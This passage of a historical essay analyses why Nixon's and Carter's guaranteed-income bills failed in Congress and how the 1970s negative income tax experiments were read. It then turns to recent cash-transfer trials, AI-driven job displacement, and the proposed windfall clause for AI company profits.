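Senator Williams attacked the design. At his request, the welfare department prepared tables that added up everything a family could receive in each of four cities, and on April 30, 1970, he took the committee through them. In the Chicago table, a mother with three children who earned $5,000 a year had a total family income of $7,123 after benefits and taxes. If her employer raised her pay to $5,560, the total fell to $6,109. For each dollar of the raise, the family lost $2.81 in benefits and higher taxes.

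She would also have been $19 worse off than a mother who earned only $720. Heffernan gives the items for both:

| | Mother earning $720 | Mother earning $5,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $720 | $5,560 |
| Federal family payment | $1,600 | $0 |
| State supplement | $1,628 | $0 |
| Food stamps | $312 | $0 |
| Medicaid | $789 | $0 |
| Public housing subsidy | $1,116 | $1,116 |
| Taxes | −$37 | −$567 |
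| Total | $6,128 | $6,109 |

The federal payment and the state supplement shrank gradually as she earned more, but Medicaid did not. She lost both Medicaid and her food stamps when she lost the last of the supplement, which produced the notch.

Officials replied that only 18 percent of welfare families in Chicago, and 8 percent in New York, lived in public housing. This was a weak answer for Chicago, because both mothers in the table get the same housing subsidy, and removing it leaves the $19 gap unchanged. It was a better answer for New York, where Williams found that a mother earning $9,599 was $278 worse off than one earning $720, a result that did depend on housing. But the New York table also showed the total falling from $9,365 to $7,743 as earnings rose from $6,000 to $6,550, with the housing subsidy unchanged.

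A more serious flaw was that the tables counted Medicaid's average cost per family as income. A family cannot spend the money Medicaid pays a hospital, and a healthy family may receive almost no care. If Medicaid is left out, the Chicago mother earning $5,560 comes out $770 ahead of the mother earning $720, which is a very poor return on $4,840 of extra earnings but not a loss.

The tables also didn't compare the bill with existing law, which was the comparison that mattered most for a vote. Robert Patricelli, one of Finch's deputies, told the committee that existing law was worse, and Williams conceded that this might be true in many cases. The tables covered only families headed by women, who could already get welfare, and left out the working fathers whom the bill would add. Most of the losses came from programs that Congress had created one at a time over many years, and by rejecting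 the bill the committee kept nearly all the notches it had complained about.

Still, Williams's questions hurt the plan, because the administration had promoted it as an incentive to work and had to respond. It could smooth out a notch only by paying more to families above it or less to families below it. Moynihan wrote that with each adjustment "some family somewhere" lost a benefit it already had. So every concession to Williams gave the welfare rights campaign another grievance. The economist Leland Neuberg argues in a 2004 working paper that Nixon intended his separate revenue-sharing plan for the states to prevent such losses. That plan was not part of the bill before the committee.

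Even without a notch, the reward for work was smaller than advertised. George Shultz, the labor secretary, conceded to the House committee that in about forty states the federal payment and the state supplement together would fall by 67 cents for each dollar earned. Friedman added the payroll tax and put the total loss at 71.5 cents.

### Deserving and undeserving

In *The Failed Welfare Revolution* (2008), the sociologist Brian Steensland attributes the failure to how Americans divide the poor. He argues that they see some people as deserving help, because they work or cannot work, and others as undeserving, because they could work and do not. The old programs followed that division, but Nixon's plan removed it by putting a father with a full-time job and a mother on welfare under the same formula and the same name. Henderson, an economist who thinks the country was lucky the bills failed,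 still says Steensland presents the arguments on each side fairly.

Much of what opponents said supports this. Herman Talmadge of Georgia thought a guaranteed income "would undermine the best qualities of this nation." Long (1971) attached tables to *Welfare Reform or Is It?*, a Senate speech on H.R. 1, that counted the illegitimate children on welfare and sorted absent fathers by their whereabouts and by how long ago they had left. Those figures had much more to do with whether the families deserved the money than with the bill's formula. The laws that passed also fit this explanation, since one paid people who could not work and the other paid people who did.

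Zelleke objects that the public did not kill the plan. Both bills passed the House, the chamber closest to the voters, and Nixon won easily in 1972 after proposing them. The second point is weak, because by then he had stopped talking about the plan and his opponent had become famous for a bigger one. The House votes are stronger evidence. In 1971, 234 members voted to keep the family payment when given a vote on that question alone. They included three-quarters of the members from outside the South, who must have badly misjudged their constituents if Americans as a whole could not accept a program that ignored the line.

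A narrower version of Steensland's argument explains the defeat better. Opponents cared a great deal about the line between the deserving and undeserving poor, while most supporters did not care much about the plan. Moynihan himself wrote that the idea had almost no public backing. A determined minority with a committee chair on its side can defeat a majority whose support is that weak.

### Nixon's part

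Nixon told the country that his plan was not a guaranteed income, and Shultz told the House committee the same. William Safire, a White House speechwriter, explained to a critic that the point was "to make a radical proposal seem conservative." The Burkes thought this was shrewd up to a point, since a bill's label can matter more than its contents. But calling the payment "family assistance" also invited an argument over whether parents or the government should support children.

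Nixon hurt the bill with both conservatives and liberals by presenting a guaranteed income as "workfare." Conservatives looked for the work requirement and found that a father who refused a job lost only his own share of the payment. Moynihan later wrote that there was no work requirement. The columnist William F. Buckley called it "boob-bait for conservatives" and came out against the bill the day before the House passed it. Liberals disliked how the president described their own idea. On October 28, 1970, three weeks before the committee voted, Nixon told a crowd in Longview, Texas, that a man who refused work "should not be paid to loaf by a hardworking taxpayer." He was there to help George Bush, a congressman whose opponents were attacking him for supporting the plan. Bush lost his race for the Senate.

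By then Nixon had probably stopped wanting the bill. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary on July 13, 1970, that the president "wants to be sure it's killed by Democrats" while making a show of support, and added, "don't let it pass, can't afford it." Haldeman did not record whether "afford" referred to money or votes. In public, Nixon kept endorsing the plan, agreed to Ribicoff's test in August, and invited members of the Finance Committee to California. Of the five conservatives Heffernan lists, only Bennett promised support.

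Nixon's doubts can explain only part of the failure, because Long had sent the bill back on May 1, ten weeks before the diary entry. The doubts may have been partly a result of that first defeat. The historian Felicia Kornbluh emphasizes the effects of the Vietnam War, and the timing fits that explanation better. Nixon announced the invasion of Cambodia on the evening of April 30, the day Williams presented his tables. The invasion took up the president's attention and cost him standing in Congress just when the bill needed both. In the following weeks Finch had a breakdown and left the department, and Moynihan arranged to go back to Harvard.

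Nixon's retreat matters more for the second bill. In August 1971, when Heffernan thinks passage was most likely, Nixon asked Congress to delay the program for a year, and Ribicoff said this doomed it. In 1972 Nixon refused to bargain. The historian Michelmore writes that the administration had disowned the plan by the end. Wicker wondered whether a conservative president could have made the idea acceptable by arguing for it openly for several years, but admitted that this might not have worked.

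### Would the $1,600 grow or shrink?

Much of the fight was over how large the guarantee would be in ten years, which the bill did not specify. H. Allen Smith, who had warned the House that the $1,600 would grow, said that "the sky will be the limit." The columnist James Kilpatrick predicted that federal payments would at least double and that the recipients would be a permanent class. Henderson still makes a version of this case. He argues that supporters of a guaranteed income promise it will replace other programs, but most of their allies want more spending, and the guarantee ends up being added to the existing programs.

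The administration gave people reasons to doubt its numbers. Moynihan had told Nixon in a 1969 letter that two weeks' growth in the national product could all but end family poverty. Henderson calculates that this growth was about 0.12 percent of the national product, and that even the cheapest plan would have cost more than four times as much. The Finance Committee's staff found that the official forecast assumed Congress would never raise the payment, recipients would not change their behavior, and unemployment would stay at 3.5 percent, although it had already passed 4 percent. On those assumptions, the plan would cost less by 1976 than the $5 billion a year expected for AFDC. But if the plan's rolls grew as fast as AFDC's, it would cost $6.5 billion.

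Welfare advocates expected the opposite from the same bill. It set the payment in fixed dollars and did not adjust it for inflation. If Congress had not raised the $1,600 payment, it would have bought only about as much in 1977 as $970 did in 1969. The bill also did not require states to raise their supplements, and a state that paid more than the poverty line could cut its payments to that level. A recipient in New York could reasonably suspect that the low national payment would become the norm and that her state's payments would gradually fall toward it.

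Both sides could cite H.R. 1 to support their arguments. The guarantee went up by half in fourteen months, just as Smith had warned. But the loss of food stamps canceled the gain for the poorest families, and the states no longer had to add to the guarantee.

Neither side believed the guaranteed income would stay at the level set in the bill. Advocates feared it would lose value and conservatives feared it would grow, so no provision could have reassured both. An automatic adjustment for inflation would have reassured advocates but confirmed conservatives' fears, and a ceiling would have done the reverse. A later Congress could also have repealed either one. Compromise on the amount was therefore nearly useless, because each side was voting on the amount it expected, not the amount in the bill.

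### Which explanations also cover 1972 and 1978?

The invasion of Cambodia, Finch's collapse and the December filibusters all happened in 1970. They may have ended the plan's best chance of passing, if Moynihan was right that sixty senators would have voted for it, but they cannot explain why it failed again. Nixon's loss of interest partly explains the defeat in 1970 and better explains the one in 1972. It does not explain why Carter's plan failed, since Carter never tried to hide what he was proposing or arranged for Congress to kill it.

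The design explanation also weakens after 1970. H.R. 1 removed food stamps from the package, so families had one less benefit to lose by earning more. Carter's plan would have merged AFDC, food stamps and aid to the aged and disabled into one payment, which was close to what Friedman and Williams had asked for, but it made less progress in Congress than Nixon's. Notches were a real fault and gave opponents a useful argument, but removing most of them did not win a majority. The welfare rights campaign cannot explain the 1978 failure either, since the organization behind it had closed in 1975.

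Steensland's account and the labor-market account both generalize better. In 1972 Congress took the aged, blind and disabled out of the family bill and gave them cash, while Long offered everyone else who could work a job instead. In 1978 Carter tried to restore the distinction between people who could work and people who couldn't by giving a lower guarantee to families with an adult able to work, but his plan still failed. This counts somewhat against Steensland, whose account implies that a plan respecting the distinction should have done better. But even $2,300 for a family with an adult able to work may have been too much for people who wanted to pay only for work.

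Opposition to the payment does not show which of these two accounts is right, because both predict it. They differ on where the opposition should have come from, and the evidence on that is mixed. The 1970 House vote split overwhelmingly by region, as the labor-market account requires. The October 1972 Senate vote did not, since at least thirty of the fifty-two senators who set Ribicoff's plan aside came from outside the South.

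In every case, the outcome matched what the committee chairman wanted. Mills wanted the family payment, and the House passed it twice. Ullman did not want Carter's version, and the House never voted on it. Long opposed all of the bills, and no guaranteed income for families passed the Senate while he ran the Finance Committee, although the two programs he favored did. But Long was chairman for the whole decade, so there is no period without him for comparison. The best substitute is the 1972 vote on Ribicoff's plan, which Long could no longer keep off the floor. The plan got 34 votes, which suggests that by then it lacked enough support among other senators too.

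## What did the negative income tax experiments find, and how were the results read?

Opponents of the guaranteed-income bills said that poor people would work less if the government guaranteed them a minimum income. While Congress debated the point, federal researchers were paying families to test it. Economists at the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind President Johnson's war on poverty, had proposed the experiments. They assumed that families would work somewhat less, because the guarantee would make time off more affordable and the benefit-reduction rate would make each hour of work pay less, but they wanted to know how much less. Robert Levine, one of the economists, recalls in a retrospective written with colleagues that the agency's congressional liaison called the plan an experiment on "how to kill a program on the Hill."

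### What the researchers tested

Researchers ran four experiments in the United States, and the Canadian and Manitoba governments paid for a fifth, called Mincome. The details below come from Widerquist's *A Failure to Communicate* (2002) and Gary Burtless's survey of the American results in Munnell's conference volume, *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* (1986).

| Experiment | Dates | Families | Who took part | Guarantee | Benefit-reduction rate |
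|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Two-parent families in declining cities | 50 to 125 percent of the poverty line | 30 to 70 percent |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | Mostly two-parent families | 50 to 100 percent | 30 to 70 percent |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 | Black families, 59 percent headed by single mothers | 77 or 101 percent | 40 or 60 percent |
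| Seattle and Denver | 1970–80 | 4,800 | Two-parent families and single mothers | 92 to 135 percent | 50 or 70 percent, or a rate that fell as income rose |
| Mincome, Manitoba | 1975–78 | 1,300 | Urban and rural families | C$3,800 to C$5,800 | 35, 50 or 75 percent |

In each American experiment, researchers randomly assigned families either to a payment plan or to a control group, which got no payment but could still claim ordinary welfare. Most plans lasted three years. In Seattle and Denver, a quarter of the families had five-year plans, and a few were promised twenty years, but the government cancelled the twenty-year plans in 1980.

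The researchers sorted families by income before assigning them to plans. To make the budget go further, they put more of the poorest families into the cheaper plans and more of the better-off into the generous ones, with random assignment only within each income group. Analysts therefore have to compare families within the same group. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, write that the early researchers did not always do this properly.

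Every plan was more generous than Nixon's, whose $1,600 guarantee was 43 percent of the poverty line, not counting food stamps. In Seattle and Denver, the three guarantees for a family of four were $3,800, $4,800 and $5,600 (Cain and Wissoker, *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, 1988). Payments there reached zero at incomes between $5,429 and $12,000, compared with $3,920 under Nixon's plan. Burtless thought no feasible reform could offer everyone benefits like those in Seattle and Denver. The Seattle-Denver experiment was the largest and gave the most precise results, but it tested a policy that Congress was not close to passing.

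### How much less people worked

Burtless averaged the changes in hours worked per year, giving more weight to the larger samples.

| Experiment | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 hours (−1.2%) | −56 (−24.6%) | |
| Rural | −56 (−2.8%) | −178 (−27.9%) | |
| Gary | −114 (−6.5%) | +14 (+5.0%) | −112 (−30.0%) |
| Seattle and Denver | −164 (−8.8%) | −128 (−17.9%) | −144 (−14.0%) |
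| Weighted average | −119 (−7.0%) | −93 (−17.0%) | −133 (−17.0%) |

Robins (1985), in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings*, estimated that husbands cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Wives cut their hours by a larger percentage than husbands did, partly because most wives had little paid work to begin with. In New Jersey, wives in the control group averaged between four and five hours a week.

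Widerquist estimates that married women and teenagers living with their parents each reduced their work by roughly 20 to 30 percent. The economist Robinson Hollister, who worked on the experiments, says families worked about 35 hours a week in total and cut that by 13 percent, with the first, second and third earners each working about an hour and a half less. The researchers disagreed about what teenagers did with the time. Eric Hanushek, in the 1986 volume, concluded that more of them stayed in school, enough to offset almost all of the drop in work. Widerquist reports better school performance in some studies but no extra hours of schooling.

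Few people quit work for good. In Gary, Seattle and Denver, most of the reduction in work came from people who spent longer between jobs, and those who had jobs cut their weekly hours only a little. Harold Watts, who helped run the New Jersey experiment, did not remember anyone who took the grant and sat on the porch for three years.

Even so, small reductions in work were expensive for the program. Two-parent families in Seattle and Denver received $2,700 a year more in benefits than control families (in 1985 dollars), but husbands and wives together earned almost $1,800 less. Their incomes therefore rose by only about $900, and Burtless asked whether taxpayers would spend $3 to raise a poor family's income by $1. The economist Robert Hall objected to judging the program by that ratio. The ratio leaves out the time the family gained, which it evidently valued more than the lost wages. But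 a legislator who had promised to raise the incomes of the poor would have found the figure hard to defend.

The experiments also helped researchers estimate the budget cost of combining an adequate guarantee with a strong reward for work. Burtless reported simulations in which a national guarantee at the poverty line cost roughly $60 billion a year more than existing welfare and food stamps with a moderate benefit-reduction rate, and roughly $20 billion more with a high one. A lower rate encourages people already on the program to work, but it also brings in more families, who then work a little less, and total work in the country falls.

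### Three ways the figures could be wrong

Families who received payments got more if they reported earning less, so they had a reason to hide earnings that the control group lacked. Researchers checked two of the experiments against the records that employers filed for unemployment insurance. In Gary, the whole drop in earnings disappeared, along with much of the drop in employment. In Seattle and Denver, the drop in wives' earnings almost vanished, while the drops reported for husbands and single mothers proved only slightly too large. Burtless argued that this was no comfort, because hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost ones. The economist Orley Ashenfelter replied that a national program would use the government's own income records and lose little this way. His objection seems right for wages from regular employers, but much less so for cash jobs, which appear in no records.

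The length of the experiments is harder to correct for. Watts compared a three-year payment to a sale on time off, which people would stock up on while it lasted, making the measured drop in work too large. But a worker who knows the payment will stop in three years may be afraid to give up a steady job, which would make the measured drop too small. The Seattle and Denver experiments tested both three-year and five-year plans. Husbands on five-year plans cut their hours by as much as 13 percent, about twice the cut among those on three-year plans. Wives cut theirs by up to 27 percent and single mothers by up to 32 percent. Widerquist considers it unwarranted to say that a permanent program would certainly have had a larger effect. The five-year results are still the best evidence on the question, and they support Burtless, at least for plans as generous as those.

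Widerquist's main complaint concerns wages. If a few hundred families in a large city work less, employers hire other people at the same pay. If every low-wage worker in the country has a guarantee and works less, employers run short of labor and have to pay more, which draws some of the workers back. How far they come back depends on how badly employers need them:

- If employers refuse to pay a cent more, hours fall by the full amount the experiments measured.
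- If they need a fixed number of workers at any price, hours do not fall at all and wages rise.

The truth lies between these, so according to Widerquist the experiments gave the largest plausible drop in work, the highest cost to taxpayers and the smallest gain in recipients' incomes. That holds only if people cut their work as much under a three-year plan as they would under a permanent one, and the results of the five-year plans cast doubt on this.

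According to the labor-market account of the bills' defeat, Southern employers feared that a guarantee would let workers turn down bad jobs and so push up wages. The four American experiments could not detect such an effect. Mincome might have, because every low-income family in the town of Dauphin could join. But Dauphin had no randomly chosen control group, and the governments shut the project down in 1978 without funding an analysis of its data.

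Researchers are still revising the basic numbers. Riddell and Riddell went back to the archives in Winnipeg, digitized the missing Mincome records and increased the sample of couples by 65 percent, to 821. They also found that the original New Jersey analysts had used only 693 of the 1,357 families, mainly couples who stayed together and answered nearly every survey, and only the middle two years of data. Using the full samples, they estimated these changes in hours per year:

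| Site | Husbands | Wives |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −35 (not statistically significant) | −86 (−36%) |
| Denver | −173 (−10%) | −101 (−21%) |
| Winnipeg | −123 (−8%) | −144 (−26%) |

They left out Gary and Seattle because the random assignment there appears to have failed. In Seattle, men in the payment group were earning much less than men in the control group before the payments began. The likely cause is Boeing's near collapse, which pushed the city's unemployment rate to 14 percent in 1971. All the control families joined in December 1970, but half of the payment group joined between August and October 1971, after the worst of the layoffs.

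### The early results from New Jersey

The first experiment was two years old when the Senate took up Nixon's plan, and the researchers thought they were at least three years from a meaningful answer. The historian Alice O'Connor says, in the account by Levine and colleagues, that Moynihan pressed them to give an answer anyway. Their preliminary report showed no sign that the payments reduced work, and the administration used it in testimony for the bill.

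Senator Williams accused families in the experiment of drawing both welfare and the experimental payment, and asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate. David Kershaw, who ran the experiment, stayed in the office almost constantly to keep investigators from reading families' confidential files. The auditors concluded that the results were premature, as the researchers had said before releasing them.

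The early report was about right for husbands, who worked 1 percent less in the final figures, but badly wrong for wives, who worked 25 percent less. The report did not visibly help the plan in the committee, and it probably did some harm later. The administration had told Congress that the effect was zero, so finding even the small effect the economists had always expected could look like a refutation.

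### The Speenhamland memo

In April 1969, before Nixon announced the plan, a White House aide who opposed the family payment, Martin Anderson, gave him a memo about a much older case, made up largely of extracts from the historian Karl Polanyi. In 1795 magistrates in the English county of Berkshire, meeting at Speenhamland, agreed to top up laborers' wages out of local taxes, on a scale that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. A royal commission in 1834 blamed such allowances for idleness and low pay, and Polanyi repeated much of the charge in *The Great Transformation* (1944).

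The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman made the memo famous in *Utopia for Realists*, where he says it changed Nixon's mind and kept the country from getting a basic income. The dates do not fit this story. Nixon announced the plan almost four months after he got the memo, sent Congress a bill and supported it until the House passed it in April 1970. The first private sign that Nixon wanted the plan to fail is in Haldeman's diary for July 1970, fifteen months after the memo, and the reason recorded there is that Nixon could not afford it.

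The memo did have some effect. Moynihan writes in his book that Nixon asked him to answer it, and that his staff had to find out quickly what historians then thought of Speenhamland. The economist Mark Blaug had argued in 1963 that the allowances were a response to low wages and seasonal unemployment, not their cause. The memo may also have made Nixon talk more about work, which is a weaker version of Bregman's claim. But Anderson's superior, Arthur Burns, was already pressing for a work requirement, and Nixon hardly needed the example of Speenhamland to dislike paying people who did not work.

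### Divorce in Seattle and Denver

The finding that hurt the guaranteed income most was about family breakup, not work hours. In 1977 the sociologists Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma reported that in the first two years of the Seattle and Denver experiment, families who received payments broke up almost twice as often as the control families. In their final report in 1983, they put the increase at 40 to 60 percent among white and Black couples.

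Economists had expected a negative income tax to keep more couples together, because it paid a mother whether or not her husband stayed, while AFDC rarely helped her if he did. On the least generous plans in Seattle and Denver, a couple with two children was guaranteed $3,800. A mother who left with the children was guaranteed $3,200, about what AFDC already offered her, so these plans gave her a new reason to stay without adding a financial reason to leave. Only the generous plans, which offered a separated mother up to $5,000, could be expected to encourage separation. Yet the sociologists found the largest increase in separations on the least generous plans and almost none on the most generous. They suggested that families knew more about the experimental payments than about welfare, found them easier to claim and felt less ashamed of taking them.

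The finding appeared five years after Nixon's plan failed, so it cannot explain the votes of 1970 and 1972 and is relevant only to the failure of Carter's bill. Joseph Califano, Carter's secretary of health, education and welfare, had argued that welfare gave poor fathers a reason to leave home and that the bill would remove it. *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages* (Cain and Wissoker, 1987) reports that Moynihan and Long both confronted Califano with the new result in Senate hearings. Moynihan wrote to William F. Buckley in 1978 that a guaranteed income now looked "calamitous."

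Widerquist takes that letter to mean that the drop in work also helped change Moynihan's mind. But Moynihan's hearing on November 15 to 17, 1978, suggests that the drop mattered little to him. Cain and Wissoker quote him as saying that the world would go on if white men worked 3.2 hours less a week, but that "breaking up families is a large event." When Jodie Allen of the Labor Department called the effects marginal, he asked whether a 60 percent increase was "marginal, ma'am."

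The divorce finding may have weakened support for Carter's bill, since newspapers had carried it from November 1977, while the bill was still alive. Moynihan's hearing came too late to affect the bill, because House leaders had given up on it five months earlier, in June 1978. The finding certainly made the idea of a guaranteed income harder to revive. The political scientist Gilbert Steiner wrote a few years later that the evidence had persuaded key politicians that any affordable guaranteed income would weaken families.

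The economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data in the 1980s. The experiment had offered three programs to couples with children: 473 couples got the payments alone, 544 got job training and counseling, and 870 got both. Another 547 served as controls. The original researchers had analyzed the payments and the training together, though the training might itself have helped some wives to leave by raising what they could earn. Cain and Wissoker separated the two, left out childless couples, whom no bill would have covered, and used all the years of data. They found 14 percent more breakups among couples who got only the payments, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They thought the lasting effect was 5 percent or less. The payments may have hastened separations that would have happened anyway, which would explain why the early figures were so alarming.

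Tuma defended the original result at the 1986 conference. In the version of the reanalysis that Cain presented there, as Munnell reports, breakups rose by 17 percent among white couples and 31 percent among Black couples. Tuma considered those increases large enough to matter, and said they lacked statistical significance because Cain had divided the data into small samples. She added that researchers who combined the Seattle and Denver data with New Jersey's had found a significant increase. Her defense was fair, because an estimate can be too imprecise to prove an effect without proving that the effect is zero.

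Riddell and Riddell have since offered a better explanation of the dispute. Analyzing the two cities separately, they found that marital breakups rose by 7 percentage points in Seattle, where the random assignment had failed, and by only 1.5 points in Denver, which could easily be chance. Smaller samples would make Denver's estimate less certain, but would not be expected to shrink it to a fifth of Seattle's. In Winnipeg the increase was close to zero, and the share of wives who said they were satisfied with their marriages was 12 percentage points higher among those offered payments than in the control group. So the finding that turned Moynihan against the guaranteed income probably came from the layoffs at Boeing, or from something else that made the two groups of Seattle families different at the start.

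### How the press and the scholars read the numbers

Widerquist collected about fifty newspaper and magazine articles. Many writers treated any drop in work as proof that the idea had failed, and several mocked the government for spending millions to learn that people work less when someone pays them not to. United Press International reported that adults might give up looking for work, though the researchers had not found this. In 1980 a Colorado senator, Bill Armstrong, called the project an acknowledged failure. Almost no journalist asked how large a drop would be acceptable or mentioned that wages might rise.

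Widerquist also blames the researchers. They knew that their figures for lost work and added cost were upper limits in a national labor market, but most presented them to Congress as estimates of what would happen. He suggests that supporters were wrong to agree to the experiments at all. A trial of Social Security before 1935 would surely have shown that people save less and retire earlier when they expect a pension, and opponents would have used that against it. This is a reasonable warning about measuring only a policy's costs, but Social Security's supporters would not have needed to fear a trial that also measured how many old people the program kept out of poverty.

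Scholars still disagreed in 1993, when two economists wrote in the *Journal of Labor Economics* that the experiments had found few adverse effects and two others, in the same issue, described an avalanche of negative results. Both pairs could cite real figures, because no one had said in advance what result would count as success.

### Are newer trials read any better?

About thirty randomized trials of cash payments are under way or recently finished in the United States, many of them sponsored by local governments. One of the most relevant is by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund. Its researchers enrolled low-income adults in two states between October 2019 and October 2020 and paid some of them $1,000 a month for three years. According to Riddell and Riddell, labor force participation fell by 2 percentage points, recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4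 fewer hours a week, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much.

That is about 70 hours a year for each recipient, less than the 119 that husbands gave up on average in the 1970s. But the OpenResearch payment, unlike a negative income tax, did not shrink as a person earned more, so recipients had one less reason to cut their hours. Most of the trial also took place during the pandemic. The new numbers therefore cannot simply replace the old ones in estimating what a guaranteed income like Nixon's would do today.

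Other recent results have disappointed supporters for reasons unrelated to work. During the first year of the pandemic, researchers gave poor Americans single payments of between $500 and $2,000 and found no effect on financial hardship or mental health. A one-time payment is a weak test, and the government was sending out large amounts of aid at the same time. Baby's First Years was a stronger test. It gave low-income mothers of newborns either $333 or $20 a month, and its researchers reported in 2025 that after four years they found no significant difference in development between the two groups of children.

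Newer researchers measure more than their predecessors did. Many track health, stress and financial security as well as hours worked, and list publicly, before they have the data, the outcomes they will examine, which makes it harder to feature a surprising one afterward. Interpretation has improved less, and popular writers now tend to misread the 1970s evidence in the opposite direction. Riddell and Riddell cite an article in *Vice* that called Mincome a "staggering success" because men had cut their hours by only 1 percent and married women by 3 percent. Those figures come from a 1991 study whose data nobody can reproduce, and the full records show cuts of 8 percent for men and 26 percent for married women. A World Bank review in 2020 was more careful but still reported that the experiments found no effect or moderate reductions.

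The next large trials may be paid for by an AI company. Anthropic announced in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it would commit $200 million to trials and evaluations of promising public policies. In July it published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which sets five priorities:

- how companies bring AI into workplaces
- retraining
- income support for displaced workers
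- giving workers a stake in AI's growth
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for about seven to forty projects. The government spent about $100 million at the time on the four American experiments, which all tested a single idea. Prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s, so that would be about $300 million today, more than the whole fund.

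Two parts of the agenda respond to faults of the 1970s trials. Anthropic wants longer income pilots that pay enough to live on, with researchers measuring well-being, family stability, child development and how recipients spend their time, as well as work. It also suggests a "fire drill" in which a whole state rapidly expands a retraining or job placement program. A trial that large could start to show how employers respond, which the American experiments could not.

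The company also asks researchers to share findings at milestones, reasoning that an early signal can be more useful than a late answer. That is sensible if AI changes the labor market within a few years, but it repeats an old risk. Moynihan wanted early results from the New Jersey researchers in 1970, and they gave him a finding of no effect that did not hold up. The fund would do better to have researchers state beforehand how uncertain an early result will be and what later result would overturn it. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, since the agenda includes comparing taxes on corporate profits, capital gains and computing power, some of which it would have to pay. Congress's auditors examined the New Jersey experiment when senators doubted it, and someone outside the company will need similar access to this research.

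### If there are fewer jobs

Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said "mechanisms such as universal basic income" would make sense if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), AI becomes a general substitute for human labor and the main problem is sharing the gains. In that case, would it still matter if a guaranteed income made people work less?

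When jobs are scarce, it would matter less to the economy if a guaranteed income led some people to stop working. Suppose 100 people want work and employers have only 90 jobs. If five of the 100 decide to live on a guarantee, the 90 jobs stay filled, unemployment falls from ten people to five, and the country produces as much as before. Analysts of the 1970s experiments assumed that when a person stopped working, the work went undone, which was reasonable for most of the places they studied. Where jobs are scarce, that assumption fails, and the drop in hours among recipients greatly overstates the loss to everyone else.

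A guaranteed income would still cost taxpayers money after mass layoffs, but for a different reason. Under Nixon's 1970 formula, a family earning $3,000 would have received $460. If the father lost his job and could not find another, the family would have received $1,600. The government would have paid the extra $1,140 whether or not he wanted to work. After mass layoffs, the budget would depend mainly on how many families fell below the break-even income, and much less on how many chose to work less. The best estimates from the 1970s, which measured how much people cut back on work, would no longer address the first question Congress needed to ask.

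AI might also reduce demand for some workers while hospitals, schools and builders still struggled to hire. A guarantee that drew people away from those jobs would then worsen the shortages, and the old findings would still apply there. Wages would also matter more than they did in the 1970s results, since a guarantee could raise pay in jobs AI could not do and speed up the replacement of people in jobs it could.

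Two of the American sites, Seattle and Gary, went through something like the sudden collapse in labor demand that some people now fear from AI. In Gary, a steel town of 175,000, newspapers in 1971 expected 25,000 layoffs. Riddell and Riddell set aside the results from both sites, probably because the payment and control groups joined at different points in the slump. A test of a guaranteed income during an AI-driven downturn should enroll both groups in the same weeks.

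## Could a company's promise to give away a windfall be enforced?

A windfall clause would be funded from company profits, whereas Nixon's plan would have been funded from federal revenue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a clause in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under which an AI company would give humanity as a whole any yearly profits above a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company would expect to reach the ceiling. Its value to everyone else would depend on whether they could trust the company to keep it.

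### How much a company would owe

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, develops the idea into an outline of a contract. OpenAI helped fund the work, and O'Keefe had an OpenAI address by the time it appeared. A company that builds or uses AI capable of earning windfall profits signs the contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The contract compares the company's pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a profit that looks enormous now might look ordinary in a much larger economy.

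Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company earning $2 trillion would owe:

| Profits as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | First $120 billion | 0 | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | Next $1.08 trillion | 1 percent | $10.8 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | Remaining $800 billion | 20 percent | $160 billion |
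| Above 10 percent | None | 50 percent | $0 |
| Total | $2 trillion | | $170.8 billion |

The company would give away about 8.5 percent of its $2 trillion in profits, or about $170 billion. Bostrom's version, which would give away all profits above $1 trillion, would have cost it $1 trillion. If world output were $125 trillion, the $170 billion would fall to about $161 billion, so the contract would have to specify whose estimate of world output to use.

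In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company profitable enough to owe anything. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet have since passed $120 billion in annual pre-tax profit. A signatory that earned $130 billion would owe $100 million. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments like this to start early, partly for practice and partly because a company that had already paid would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

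"The Windfall Clause" leaves open who should receive the money. One possibility it sketches is a Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Divided that way, $170.8 billion comes to about $21 per person per year. If only Americans received it, each would get about $500, or $2,000 for a family of four. Nixon's $1,600 would be worth more than $14,000 at today's prices. So even a company earning $2 trillion would not pay enough under this schedule to fund a guaranteed income. Another possibility is a fund whose expert managers would look for the projects that most improve people's lives. The paper suggests that cash alone may not be the best use of the money, since some health programs, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good per dollar.

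### Why a company might sign

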